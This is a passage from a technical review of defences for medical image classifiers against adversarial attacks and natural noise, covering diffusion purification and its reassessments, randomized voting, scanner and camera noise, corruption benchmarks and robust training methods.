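Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure reached a robust accuracy of 70.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8 levels. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra training data, scored 65.2%. On ImageNet at 4 levels, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 scored 40.9%, against 37.9% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50. Unlike most earlier denoisers placed in front of a classifier, DiffPure was tested with defence-aware attacks.

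But the attacks depended on an approximation. Following the gradient back through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing the steps. When they made the reverse process deterministic, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. This hinted at a problem, because the randomness might have been hindering the attack rather than protecting the classifier.

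Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked the same defence with better gradients. They replaced the full denoising process with a shorter one, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that an ordinary gradient computation fitted into memory. They also averaged the gradient over many random runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Robust accuracy under PGD was 46.8% with these gradients, compared with 74.4% with the adjoint method. Under AutoAttack, which is usually stronger than PGD, it was 63.6%.

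Lee and Kim also tested a common shortcut, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient from a simpler function, often one that returns the image unchanged. This gave misleadingly high accuracies. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, scored 47.2% under BPDA but 0% when Lee and Kim used its real gradient. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient of DiffPure and got 45.8%, close to Lee and Kim's estimate.

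Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, argue that even these figures overstate what purification itself does. An attacker who averages over many random runs tailors the attack to the purifier's average behaviour, but the system classifies the image after a single run. Liu and Wei found a correlation of only 0.17 between the noise from such an attack and the noise that works best against one particular run.

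Liu and Wei therefore used the same random numbers in the attack and the test. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. On ImageNet, at 4 levels, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under BPDA. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had introduced a similar test and concluded that the models mostly evade attacks through randomness and cannot remove adversarial noise. Liu and Wei cite its CIFAR-10 figure as 16.8%.

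| Test of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (Nie and colleagues) | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process (Lee and Kim) | 63.6% |
| PGD averaged over runs, shortened process (Lee and Kim) | 46.8% |
| PGD averaged over runs, full gradients (*ADBM*) | 45.8% |
| PGD, random numbers fixed (Liu and Wei) | 23.7% |

Whether the last row is fair depends on the attacker. A hospital could draw new random numbers for every photograph, and a fraudster would not know them, but the fraudster could send the same photograph several times. If an attacked image fools the system in 30% of runs, five attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to tests that purify each image only once. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) goes further and concludes that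 diffusion purification "collapses" once a test accounts for randomness and repeated submission.

A small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025) shows that a weak attack can easily make a purifier look more robust than it is. The first attack left accuracy at 69%, higher than before the attack, because it had failed to find useful gradients. A second attack, on a purifier with nine diffusion steps, started with 64 correctly classified images and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. It took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

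### What purification does to an attacked image

Liu and Wei found that purification moved images further from the clean originals, whereas Nie and colleagues had observed that purified images match them. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the originals was 1.08 after the attack and 3.64 after purification. Much of the increase comes from the randomness in purification, but the distance still rose to 2.81 with a deterministic reverse process. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly suppresses or redirects the adversarial noise.

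The remaining protection comes from compression, meaning that purification moves similar images closer together. When Liu and Wei fixed the random numbers and purified many slightly different versions of the same image, the radius of the cluster shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The classifier then receives nearly the same picture whether or not someone attacked the image, even though that picture is some distance from the original. Feature alignment has a similar aim, but it applies to features instead of pixels.

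Stronger noise compresses small differences between images more. With the standard random process, 50 forward steps left 30% of a small difference, and robust accuracy with fixed random numbers was 8.6%. At 150 steps, 20% remained and accuracy was 35.3%. Liu and Wei measured compression with random differences, so an attacker can still look for the directions that are compressed least. Even so, their measure predicted robust accuracy well across several versions of the process. They conclude that purification gives real protection, although much less than the first tests suggested.

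### Replies to the reassessments

In response, some papers train the denoiser against attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes training the diffusion model with adversarial noise that has been reshaped to look more Gaussian. *ADBM* trains a "bridge" from the noisy attacked image back to the clean one. Both methods need adversarial images for training, whereas part of DiffPure's original appeal was that it needed none.

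*PurSAMERE* (2026) instead uses a deterministic purifier and tests it against an attacker who knows the whole process, including the random seed. This answers Liu and Wei's objection, but the attack uses BPDA, whose approximate gradients had made other purifiers look much safer than they were. Exact gradients would make the test harder, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute them without memory use growing with the number of steps.

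*TARO* (2026) reports results against an attack from *DiffBreak* that makes broad, smooth changes, which are hard for denoisers to remove. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10, while *TARO*'s method remained substantially more robust. The attack limits visible difference rather than the change to each pixel, so the zeros are not directly comparable with the figures for a limit of 8 levels per pixel. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) accepts the criticism of AutoAttack and tests its purifier with 200 steps of PGD, using exact gradients and averaging over 20 random runs. This is now a respectable test, though it doesn't address the gap that Liu and Wei found between the average run and a particular one.

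### Four image scales for skin cancer

Wang and colleagues designed a lighter method for skin images that needs no training. They imagined a patient altering photographs for an insurer, and wanted a defence that could run on a portable device. They write that DiffPure takes a few minutes per image on an advanced GPU server.

It first makes four versions of the photograph, at a quarter, half, one and two times the original width. A 224-pixel photograph therefore also appears at 56, 112 and 448 pixels. The program then repeats the following block several times:

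1. Add a dose of Gaussian noise to each version.
2. Remove noise from each version with total-variation denoising.
3. Clip the pixel values to the permitted range.
4. Average each version with its neighbours in scale, after resizing them to match.

Finally, the program resizes all four versions to the original size and averages them. Using several scales is meant to preserve the lesion's texture and shape.

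Total-variation denoising looks for an image x′ that is close to the noisy image x but has small differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{i,j} |x'_{i+1,j} - x'_{i,j}| + |x'_{i,j+1} - x'_{i,j}| + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left(x'_{i,j} - x_{i,j}\right)^2$$

Along one row, a rise from 100 to 140 adds 40 to the penalty whether it takes one pixel or ten, so blurring a sharp border doesn't reduce the penalty. A single pixel that stands out by 20 also adds 40, because the value goes up and back down, and changing that one pixel removes the whole amount. The method suits isolated speckle better than the fine texture of skin, where values also go up and down.

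Wang and colleagues split the noise among several blocks because simple denoisers handle heavy noise poorly. They divide a total variance of 0.125 equally among the blocks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of five blocks adds noise with a standard deviation equivalent to about 40 levels on the 0–255 scale. That is about as much noise as DiffPure adds in total to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

They tested the method on ISIC 2019, which has eight diagnostic classes. Their text gives its size as 5,331 images, but their class counts add up to 25,331, so the first digit is evidently missing. They kept a tenth of the images for testing. The attacks used 100 steps where they were iterated, and the classifier was a ResNet-50:

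| | No defence | Multiscale method |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.0% | 69.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 1.0% | 56.8% |
| BIM, ε = 2 | 0% | 62.3% |
| PGD, ε = 2 | 0% | 62.3% |
| DI-FGSM, ε = 2 | 0.04% | 59.7% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 2 | 0% | 64.3% |

DI-FGSM is an iterated attack that randomly resizes the image at each step so its noise transfers better to other models. A trained purifier, the best of the three other defences compared, scored between 34.9% and 39.1% under the same iterated attacks.

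The apparently large recovery came with a 13-point drop in clean accuracy, and ordinary moles make up 51% of the collection. A program that always answered "mole" would score about 51% under any attack. At ε = 6, the defended classifier scored about the same, between 47.8% and 53.7%, under the iterated attacks. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best number of blocks for each attack budget, using five for the smaller and three for the larger, but an insurer would not know the attacker's budget.

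They report no attack computed through the defence, and their results are consistent with this. AutoAttack did the least harm to the defended classifier and FGSM the most, the reverse of what one expects from white-box attacks. This order makes sense if the attacks targeted the undefended ResNet-50, because the perturbations would not have been optimised to survive the denoising, just as in a transfer attack. A defence-aware test need not take much computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that BPDA remains effective against simple filters, because their output stays close to their input. An attacker could combine BPDA with gradients averaged over the random noise.

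The method did help against a real transfer attack. Three iterated attacks computed on the ResNet-50 at ε = 6 reduced the accuracy of an undefended MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, to between 23.6% and 33.1%. With the defence, accuracy was between 55.7% and 57.7%. But the defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.4% to 60.6%, so a clinic that rarely faced attacks would make many more mistakes with it than without it.

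### A vote over noisy copies

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) combines denoising with the voting used in randomized smoothing. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of an image and denoises each with a simple filter before the vote. If the vote is too close, the system gives no answer. In the main version, the noise sets scattered pixels to black or white, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

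The filter is essential because the classifier never trained on noisy images. With Gaussian noise and no filter, a ResNet-18 for COVID-19 X-rays had a clean accuracy of 28.8%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Adding the median filter raised it to 94.2%.

The X-rays had three classes (COVID-19, viral pneumonia and normal), and the test set was a tenth of 3,886 images. The second collection, DermaMNIST, contains the photographs of HAM10000 reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. These are the results for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8 levels:

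| | X-rays, clean | X-rays, PGD-100 | Skin, clean | Skin, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Median filter only | 94.4% | 0.0% | 72.5% | 4.0% |
| MedRDF | 91.2% | 89.6% | 69.0% | 64.1% |

The skin results are less impressive than they look, because ordinary moles make up 67% of HAM10000. The defended classifier did barely better on clean images than one that always answers "ordinary mole", and slightly worse than that under attack.

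Other results suggest that the attacks did not target the defence. On the skin images, a ResNet-50 with MedRDF scored 68.7% on clean images and 78.5% under PGD-7, but a well-designed attack on the whole system would not raise accuracy. On the X-rays, accuracy at one noise setting rose with each increase in the attack budget, from 77.4% on clean images to 89.4% at 16 levels. Xu and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but they describe none that uses gradients computed through the noise and the filter.

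They also report that MedRDF was about 87% accurate on X-rays under two query attacks. The attacks probably queried the bare classifier rather than the full system, although this is unclear. The first attack, SPSA, used batches of 128 for up to 100 iterations. MedRDF took 3.8 seconds per X-ray, so a full SPSA attack through it would take more than 13 hours for one X-ray.

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that a vote over 10,000 copies gives a different winner from a vote over an unlimited number. This doesn't limit how far an attacker can shift the vote, so voting here brings no guarantee against attackers. Cohen's guarantee does limit that shift, but it requires Gaussian noise.

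The margin of the vote may be more useful. For three classes, Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor should re-examine an image when the winning diagnosis leads by less than a third of the copies. On clean X-rays with a ResNet-50, this rule flagged 84% of the wrong answers and wrongly flagged only 0.6% of all images.

### Purifying only the suspicious scans

*MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) used diffusion purification for brain scans in federated learning, where hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' images. To avoid changing clean scans unnecessarily, the system first runs a detector, a masked auto-encoder trained to rebuild images from a quarter of their patches. The system then purifies the 18% of scans with the highest reconstruction errors and passes the others directly to the classifier, which combines three ResNet-18 networks.

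They tested it on Br35H, a public collection of 3,000 MRI scans labelled as tumour or healthy. The attack was PGD with seven steps and a budget of 0.015, or about 3.8 levels. Robust accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 49.5% for pFedDef, which is itself a defence that uses adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.3% for pFedDef.

Purification alone cannot explain the 38-point difference in accuracy. If the system purifies 18% of the attacked scans, it can raise accuracy on them by at most 18 points. Even if the detector ranked the attacked scans together with an equal number of clean ones, and flagged none of the clean ones, the system would purify 36% of the attacked scans and could add at most 36 points. The rest must have another cause, perhaps differences in how the two classifiers were trained. Karami and colleagues do not report their classifier's accuracy without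 the detector and purifier, a figure that would separate the effects.

Purifying a fixed share of scans is also awkward in a clinic. The system would purify 18% of scans even on a day without attacks, and if someone altered every scan, 82% would reach the classifier unpurified. The attacker in the tests had the classifier's parameters but did not try to fool the detector or the purifier. Karami and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work.

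*Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different generative model, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce realistic images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Zhang and colleagues report that their AdvPurify-GAN compares favourably with adversarial training and other purifiers on several medical datasets, under what they call standard attacks. If those attacks target only the classifier, the result is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows about the GAN. Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN, an earlier purifier of this type, with an attack that took it into account. Zhang and colleagues say they are the first to use adversarial purification in medical image analysis, but the skin-cancer method and MedFedPure both came earlier.

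### Noise in the features and a puzzle with AutoAttack

Adding noise can also disrupt an attack when no denoiser removes the noise afterwards. *Improving adversarial robustness of medical imaging systems via adding global attention noise* (Dai, Qian and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the image and to the features inside the network. The method, GATN, has one version for images where the lesion has a clear boundary and another for images where it does not. The image noise is meant to strengthen the lesion's features and move the image away from regions where the network is easy to fool. The feature noise is meant to make the network respond more smoothly to small changes.

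| Robust accuracy with GATN | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 86.66% | 87.70% |
| Skin photographs | 72.49% | 66.85% |
| Retinal photographs | 90.17% | 87.83% |

On chest X-rays, accuracy was a point higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. At the same budget this should not happen to an ordinary network, because two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions of PGD. The likely reason is that AutoAttack's standard version stops attacking an image after the first wrong answer, but with random noise the next run may give the right one. Lee and Kim saw a much larger reversal with DiffPure, where AutoAttack left accuracy 17 points higher than PGD averaged over random runs.

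A one-point difference could also come from chance or different attack settings. The skin and retinal results follow the normal order, so the X-ray figure alone is weak evidence of gradient masking. PGD averaged over many draws of the noise would be a better test on all three kinds of image.

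## Noise from cameras, scanners and image files

Most of the defences described so far were trained on computer-generated random noise or on attacks, but noise in hospital images comes from photons, radio receivers, sound waves, lenses and file formats. A defence that fails against attackers could still be useful if it handles this noise, which can affect any patient.

### How natural noise arises

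An X-ray detector counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives λ photons on average, the chance of counting exactly k is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The number of X-ray photons that reach a pixel follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ and standard deviation √λ. A pixel behind the lung that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%. A pixel behind the spine that receives 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Relative noise is therefore strongest where the body blocks most of the beam, and a lower dose makes it stronger everywhere. The detector adds electronic noise, and Michael and Yoon's *Survey of Image Denoising Methods for Medical Image Classification* describes low-dose X-ray noise as a mixture of Poisson and Gaussian noise.

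A CT scanner reconstructs each slice from X-ray measurements at many angles. An error in one measurement spreads along a line through the slice, so neighbouring pixels have related errors, and the noise is stronger in some parts of the slice than in others. Its standard deviation σ depends on the dose setting q (the tube current multiplied by the exposure time, in mAs). Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, use the relation

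$$\frac{\sigma(q)}{\sigma(q_0)} = \sqrt{\frac{q_0}{q}}$$

Lowering the setting from 200 to 25 mAs makes the noise 2.8 times as strong.

An MRI scanner records two signals at each point, both with Gaussian noise, and usually displays their combined size. If the true signal is A, the displayed value is

$$M = \sqrt{(A + n_1)^2 + n_2^2}$$

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. M follows the Rician distribution. It can't be negative, so noise brightens the dark areas. With σ = 10, a point with no signal has an average value of 12.5, while a point with a signal of 100 averages about 100.5. Averaging many displayed images would not remove this bias. (The formula is for a single receiver coil, and scanners that combine several coils can have more complicated noise.)

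Ultrasound images have a grainy pattern called speckle, which forms because echoes from the many tissue structures too small for the scanner to resolve reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. Before the scanner compresses the brightness range for display, speckle is roughly proportional to the signal, so brighter tissue varies more. The grains are often several pixels wide. OCT scans of the retina also have speckle, because light waves interfere in the same way.

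Many of the problems in skin photographs come from how they were taken. Poor focus or hand movement blurs the image, replacing each pixel with an average of its surroundings. Lighting changes the brightness and colour of large areas. Hairs, rulers and reflections can cover part of the mole, and a dermatoscope may leave the corners of the image black. JPEG compression divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and stores the fine patterns in each block less precisely than the coarse ones. The review *Skin Cancer Classification With Deep Learning* adds that smartphone photographs vary greatly in zoom, perspective and lighting.

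### Why independent pixel noise is a poor stand-in

Xue and colleagues aimed at "general noises", but their training noise is independent from pixel to pixel, equally strong everywhere and zero on average.

In CT noise, speckle and JPEG blocks, neighbouring pixels change together. Independent noise does little harm to the linear classifier because its effects on the score mostly cancel. But if the noise shifts 64 neighbouring values by the same amount and their weights share a sign, the effects add up, and the typical change in the score is up to √64 = 8 times that from independent noise of the same strength. If the weights sum to zero, the same noise doesn't change the score. The harm therefore depends on which patterns the classifier uses, and a test with independent noise doesn't measure this.

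Photon noise and speckle also vary in strength with the signal, and Rician noise does not average to zero. A single range of training noise will be too strong for some areas of an image and too weak for others.

Blur and compression are even less like random noise because they mainly remove detail. A denoiser trained on speckled images learns to smooth them, which is the wrong correction for a photograph that is already too smooth. A change in lighting gives the denoiser even less to detect, since neighbouring pixels remain consistent with each other.

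### A fracture classifier under 43 degradations

*Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* (Lin, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares types of noise on one diagnostic task, detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, in X-ray crops of 240 by 240 pixels. The researchers tested their classifier on 640 X-rays, 46% of which showed a fracture, and on 43 altered versions of that test set.

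The table shows five of these versions. The pixel change is a typical value, converted from the signal-to-noise ratios Lin and colleagues report. Precision is the share of "fracture" answers that were correct, and recall is the share of fractures the classifier found.

| | Pixel change, in levels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean X-rays | 0 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Gaussian noise, colour | 4.0 | 88.9% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
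| JPEG compression, strength 70 | 3.7 | 86.1% | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| Gaussian noise, grey | 4.0 | 84.2% | 79.9% | 87.8% |
| Blur, σ = 2 | 3.5 | 76.3% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Contrast enhancement, limit 2 | 22 | 82.5% | 92.6% | 67.5% |

Blur reduced accuracy the most even though it changed the pixels the least, probably because it erases the thin line of a fracture. The strongest blur reduced accuracy to 72.0%, and shrinking the whole X-ray to a width of 400 pixels before cropping reduced it to 71.9%. A classifier that always answered "no fracture" would be 54% accurate.

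In the two rows for Gaussian noise, grey noise did more harm than colour noise. The classifier takes three colour channels, which are identical for an X-ray. Grey noise changes all three by the same amount, whereas colour noise changes each independently. Lin and colleagues suggest that grey noise did more harm because the classifier had trained only on grey images. The results also fit well with colour noise partly cancelling out across the channels. Averaging three independent channels reduces noise of 4 levels to 2.3, and the classifier's accuracy was 88.9% with colour noise of 4 levels and 89.1% with grey noise of 2.

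Most degradations lowered precision more than recall, so the classifier raised more false alarms but still found most fractures. Contrast enhancement with CLAHE lowered recall more than precision, and at the strongest setting the classifier missed 46% of the fractures. CLAHE increases contrast separately in each small region of an image, and radiology software offers it to help people see detail. A student thesis, *Evaluating The Corruption Robustness Of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Westeneng, 2024), found that CLAHE also harmed skin classifiers.

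Screenshots, which doctors sometimes share instead of the original files, reduced accuracy to between 78.1% and 86.3%. The effect of JPEG compression is less clear, because the study reports accuracy at the strongest setting as above 81% in its text but 76.6% in its table.

### Repeated scans of a plastic body

Lin and colleagues added noise by computer. Measuring the effect of real scanner noise requires many scans of the same body, and repeated CT scans would expose a patient to needless radiation. Peng and colleagues instead scanned a life-size plastic model of a person 150 times at each of four positions and each of two dose settings. Their network had the simple task of telling whether a slice came from the head and neck, chest, abdomen and pelvis, or legs.

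At 200 mAs, a normal setting for high-quality scans, noise changed the network's answer in about 1% of the chest scans. At 25 mAs, the scanner's lowest setting, it changed the answer in 57.3%, always from chest to abdomen. The answer also changed in 28.7% of the leg scans and 18% of the head scans, but in none of the abdomen scans.

They also simulated the noise by measuring its pattern in each small patch of the slice, using 20 repeated scans, and then filtering random numbers to match it. The simulated noise changed 59.6% of the chest answers at 25 mAs, and a statistical test found no significant difference from the real scans at any position. Simulation can therefore replace repeated scanning if it reproduces how the noise is correlated and where it is strong.

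The 57.3% comes from a single network. When Peng and colleagues trained the same design 100 times on the same data, only 14 of the networks were affected at all at 25 mAs, and on average noise changed 1.2% of the chest classifications. Accuracy on ordinary test scans was nearly perfect and did not show which networks were vulnerable to noise.

To repair the original network, they simulated noise, kept the examples that changed its answer, and retrained it on them. After one round, real noise changed 15.3% of the chest answers, and after two rounds it changed none. The method resembles a mild form of adversarial training, but it searches for harmful noise only among patterns the scanner could produce. However, the test used the same four slices of the same plastic body, and recognising a chest depends on much larger shapes than diagnosing a lung nodule does.

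### Benchmarks of common degradations

The benchmark of Xu and colleagues measures how often a classifier changes its mind. It turns each test image into sequences of slightly different frames, using 14 types of change at five strengths. The types include noise, blur, brightness and rotation, and also snow, which the benchmark took over from one for everyday photographs. For r sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

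$$FP = \frac{1}{r(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x^{(i)}_j) \ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if two successive frames get different answers and 0 otherwise. The flip probability was 9.5% for a melanoma classifier, 12.4% for a classifier of diabetic eye disease and 38.1% for CheXNet, which labels chest X-rays with up to 14 diseases.

The chest figure of 38.1% is hard to compare with the others. If a change in any of the 14 labels counted as a flip, and the labels flipped independently, a rate of 3.4% per label would produce that figure. The text also attributes it to changes of scale alone, whereas the table presents it as the overall result.

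Xu and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with a form of adversarial training that varies the budget and the number of steps. The flip probabilities fell to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. A low flip probability doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because a program that always gives the same answer has a flip probability of zero. The reported skin accuracies fit a test set of 379 images, the size of the ISIC 2016 test set, in which 304 images are benign. If that was the test set, always answering "benign" would score 80.2%. The retrained melanoma classifier scored 82.4% under attack, so its stability may partly come from a bias towards answering "benign".

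*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* (Maron, Schlager and colleagues, 2021) describes a test built from 319 dermoscopic photographs, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles, all confirmed by biopsy. One altered set of the photographs imitates poor image quality, and another is used to measure whether predictions stay stable under small changes. Maron and colleagues keep the correct diagnoses secret and score other teams' predictions themselves, which makes it harder to tune a classifier to the test. All four networks they tried were susceptible to both kinds of alteration.

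*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* reports that melanoma classifiers as accurate as dermatologists also gave inconsistent answers for real photographs taken repeatedly in the same setting. Simple changes to the image, such as rotation, led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test set.

The broadest of these benchmarks for classifiers is MedMNIST-C. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, selected degradations to suit each of 12 image collections. Ultrasound and OCT images get speckle, microscope slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, and skin photographs get black corners and printed characters. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a constant answer gains nothing from a common diagnosis. These are the averages over all 12 collections:

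| | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| VGG-16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. With no special defence, it lost 7 points, while the ResNet-50 lost 19. Many of the defences in this literature were tested only on ResNets, the weakest type here.

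Di Salvo and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on degraded images. When the training included the same degradations as the test, the average AUC on degraded images rose from 84.1 to 93.3 (100 is perfect). When they left out the whole category they were testing, such as every kind of blur, it rose only to 88.1. RandAugment, a general-purpose augmentation method that uses no medical knowledge, reached 88.0. On skin photographs, the gain was 16.3 points with matching degradations and 6.8 without. Training on realistic degradations works well for the types a developer has thought of, but for other types it was hardly better than generic augmentation.

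Newer results suggest that the training method can matter as much as the network. *MoPET* (2026) reports tests of several pretrained networks on MedMNIST-C. One of them, DINOv3, lost 4.5 points of accuracy when all its parameters were retrained for the medical task, but 29.9 points when it was adapted with AdaptFormer, which trains only small added modules. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that a compact transformer did best overall under noise, blur, compression and lighting changes, although another model did better on pathology slides.

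Benchmarks that apply the same degradations to every type of medical image may miss the worst ones. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C, which applies seven general types of degradation, including Gaussian noise and motion blur but not speckle. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), 28 of the 40 degradations are specific to one type of imaging, and these dominated the failures of models that outline organs and lesions. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* describes a test that overlays hairs, rulers and reflections on 500 skin photographs.

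### Whether denoising first helps

Michael and Yoon tested whether removing natural noise from images improves a classifier. They cleaned all of ChestX-ray14 with each of six denoisers (four simple filters and two neural networks), then trained a DenseNet-121 on each cleaned version and on the original.

For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the best denoiser gave a statistically significant improvement for 3 of the 14 diseases. For networks trained from scratch, the best denoiser was significantly better than the original images for one disease and significantly worse for another. Choosing the best of six denoisers for each disease makes a few such gains more likely to occur by chance. No denoiser was consistently best, and the neural-network denoisers did about as well as the simple filters.

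The experiment's design may have limited how much denoising could help the classifiers. Michael and Yoon denoised the X-rays at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and then shrank them to 256 by 256. If the shrinking averages each block of 16 pixels into one, it reduces independent noise to a quarter even without denoising. The classifiers also trained on the same kind of images they were tested on, so they could learn to ignore the remaining noise.

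They also tested whether denoisers that restore images more accurately help the classifier more. They found almost no correlation between the classifiers' AUC and the denoisers' signal-to-noise ratio, with R² no higher than 0.07. For structural similarity, R² reached 0.37 at one noise level. This is weak evidence, because they compared only a handful of methods and measured denoising quality on a standard test image made of ellipses instead of on X-rays. Lin and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between image quality and classification accuracy, but they measured how badly an image was damaged and mixed the types of damage before comparing.

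Wen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Noises Bother Human and Neural Networks In the Same Way?*, argue that denoisers are usually trained for the wrong viewer. People barely notice the loss of fine detail, so a denoiser trained on pixel differences can discard detail that a network needs. They trained the denoiser f to reduce the loss of the network g that receives its output:

$$\min_{\theta_f} L\left(g(f(x;\theta_f)),\, y\right)$$

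One version of HGD uses the same kind of loss against adversarial noise. Wen and colleagues applied theirs to random noise on brain MRI scans with three types of tumour. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise, apparently in levels:

| | σ = 50 | σ = 70 | σ = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on clean scans | 37.0% | 35.0% | 34.3% |
| Classifier trained on noisy scans | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.0% |
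| Denoiser trained for the eye | 94.6% | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| Denoiser trained for the network | 96.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

Training the denoiser for the network helped at every noise level, but the advantage was only two to four of the 300 test scans. The largest gain is 0.014 in the paper's table but 0.140 in its text. Training the classifier on noisy scans, without a denoiser, gave nearly all of the improvement.

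The choice of loss mattered far more for HGD, because the classifier amplifies any part of an attack that a denoiser fails to remove, whereas leftover random noise mostly cancels out.

Denoising helped more when the noise level in testing differed from the level in training. With training at σ = 70 and testing at σ = 50, the classifier trained on noisy scans scored 86.0%, and the two denoisers raised this to 95.3% and 97.3%. This may be the more useful result, because a clinic cannot choose its noise level exactly. But all of these tests used Gaussian noise, and real MRI noise is Rician.

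### One defence for both kinds of noise

The two kinds of robustness appear linked in Xu's skin results. Across six networks, from VGG-19 to the original melanoma classifier, flip probability rose from 0.3% to 9.5% and accuracy under PGD at 4 levels fell from 52.8% to 0%. The other four networks ranked in almost the same order on both measures. However, the networks' clean accuracies were all within about 7 points of the accuracy of always giving the same answer, so a network that rarely answered "melanoma" could look stable in both tests.

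*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* gives better evidence, because it uses balanced accuracy. The experiment trained networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the output probabilities for a clean image and its adversarial copy. It resembles stability training with an attacker's noise in place of random noise. The networks trained at a budget of 4 levels and never saw the degradations in MedMNIST-C:

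| | OCT, ordinary | OCT, adversarial | Pathology, ordinary | Pathology, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.9% | 72.6% | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| MedMNIST-C | 27.7% | 60.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 4 | 0% | 59.0% | 0% | 57.5% |

Training against attacks also gave considerable protection against natural noise, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 10 to 12 points. It helped on four of the five collections, but not on pneumonia X-rays. The ordinary networks may have done so badly because the images were only 32 pixels wide. An accuracy of 27.7% is close to guessing with four classes, and Di Salvo's ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy on average at 224 pixels. The experiment also did not include a network trained on the degradations themselves, which would have been a stronger baseline.

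Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, designed a method for both purposes, called RTDA. For each image x, it makes a version g(x) with altered contrast and an adversarial version x + δ. The loss is

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JSD}\left(f(x),\, f(g(x)),\, f(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first term trains the network to classify the adversarial image correctly. The second, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, aligns outputs instead of features. It measures how far the three sets of output probabilities are from their average, and is zero when all three agree.

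They compared RTDA with six other ways of training. Two of these, adversarial training and AdvL (which mixes clean and adversarial images), use attacks but no contrast changes. DataAug and AugMix use contrast changes but no attacks. RobustAugMix uses both, but applies its classification loss to the clean image. The sixth is ordinary training. The attack was PGD with 20 steps:

| | Chest X-rays | Mammograms | Lung ultrasound |
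|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 6,432 | 9,173 | 3,119 |
| Budget in training | 2 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Best under attack | Adversarial training, 3 to 5 points above RTDA at larger budgets | RTDA, up to a budget of 8 | Adversarial training |
| Best under altered contrast | DataAug and AugMix | DataAug, then RTDA | AugMix and RobustAugMix |
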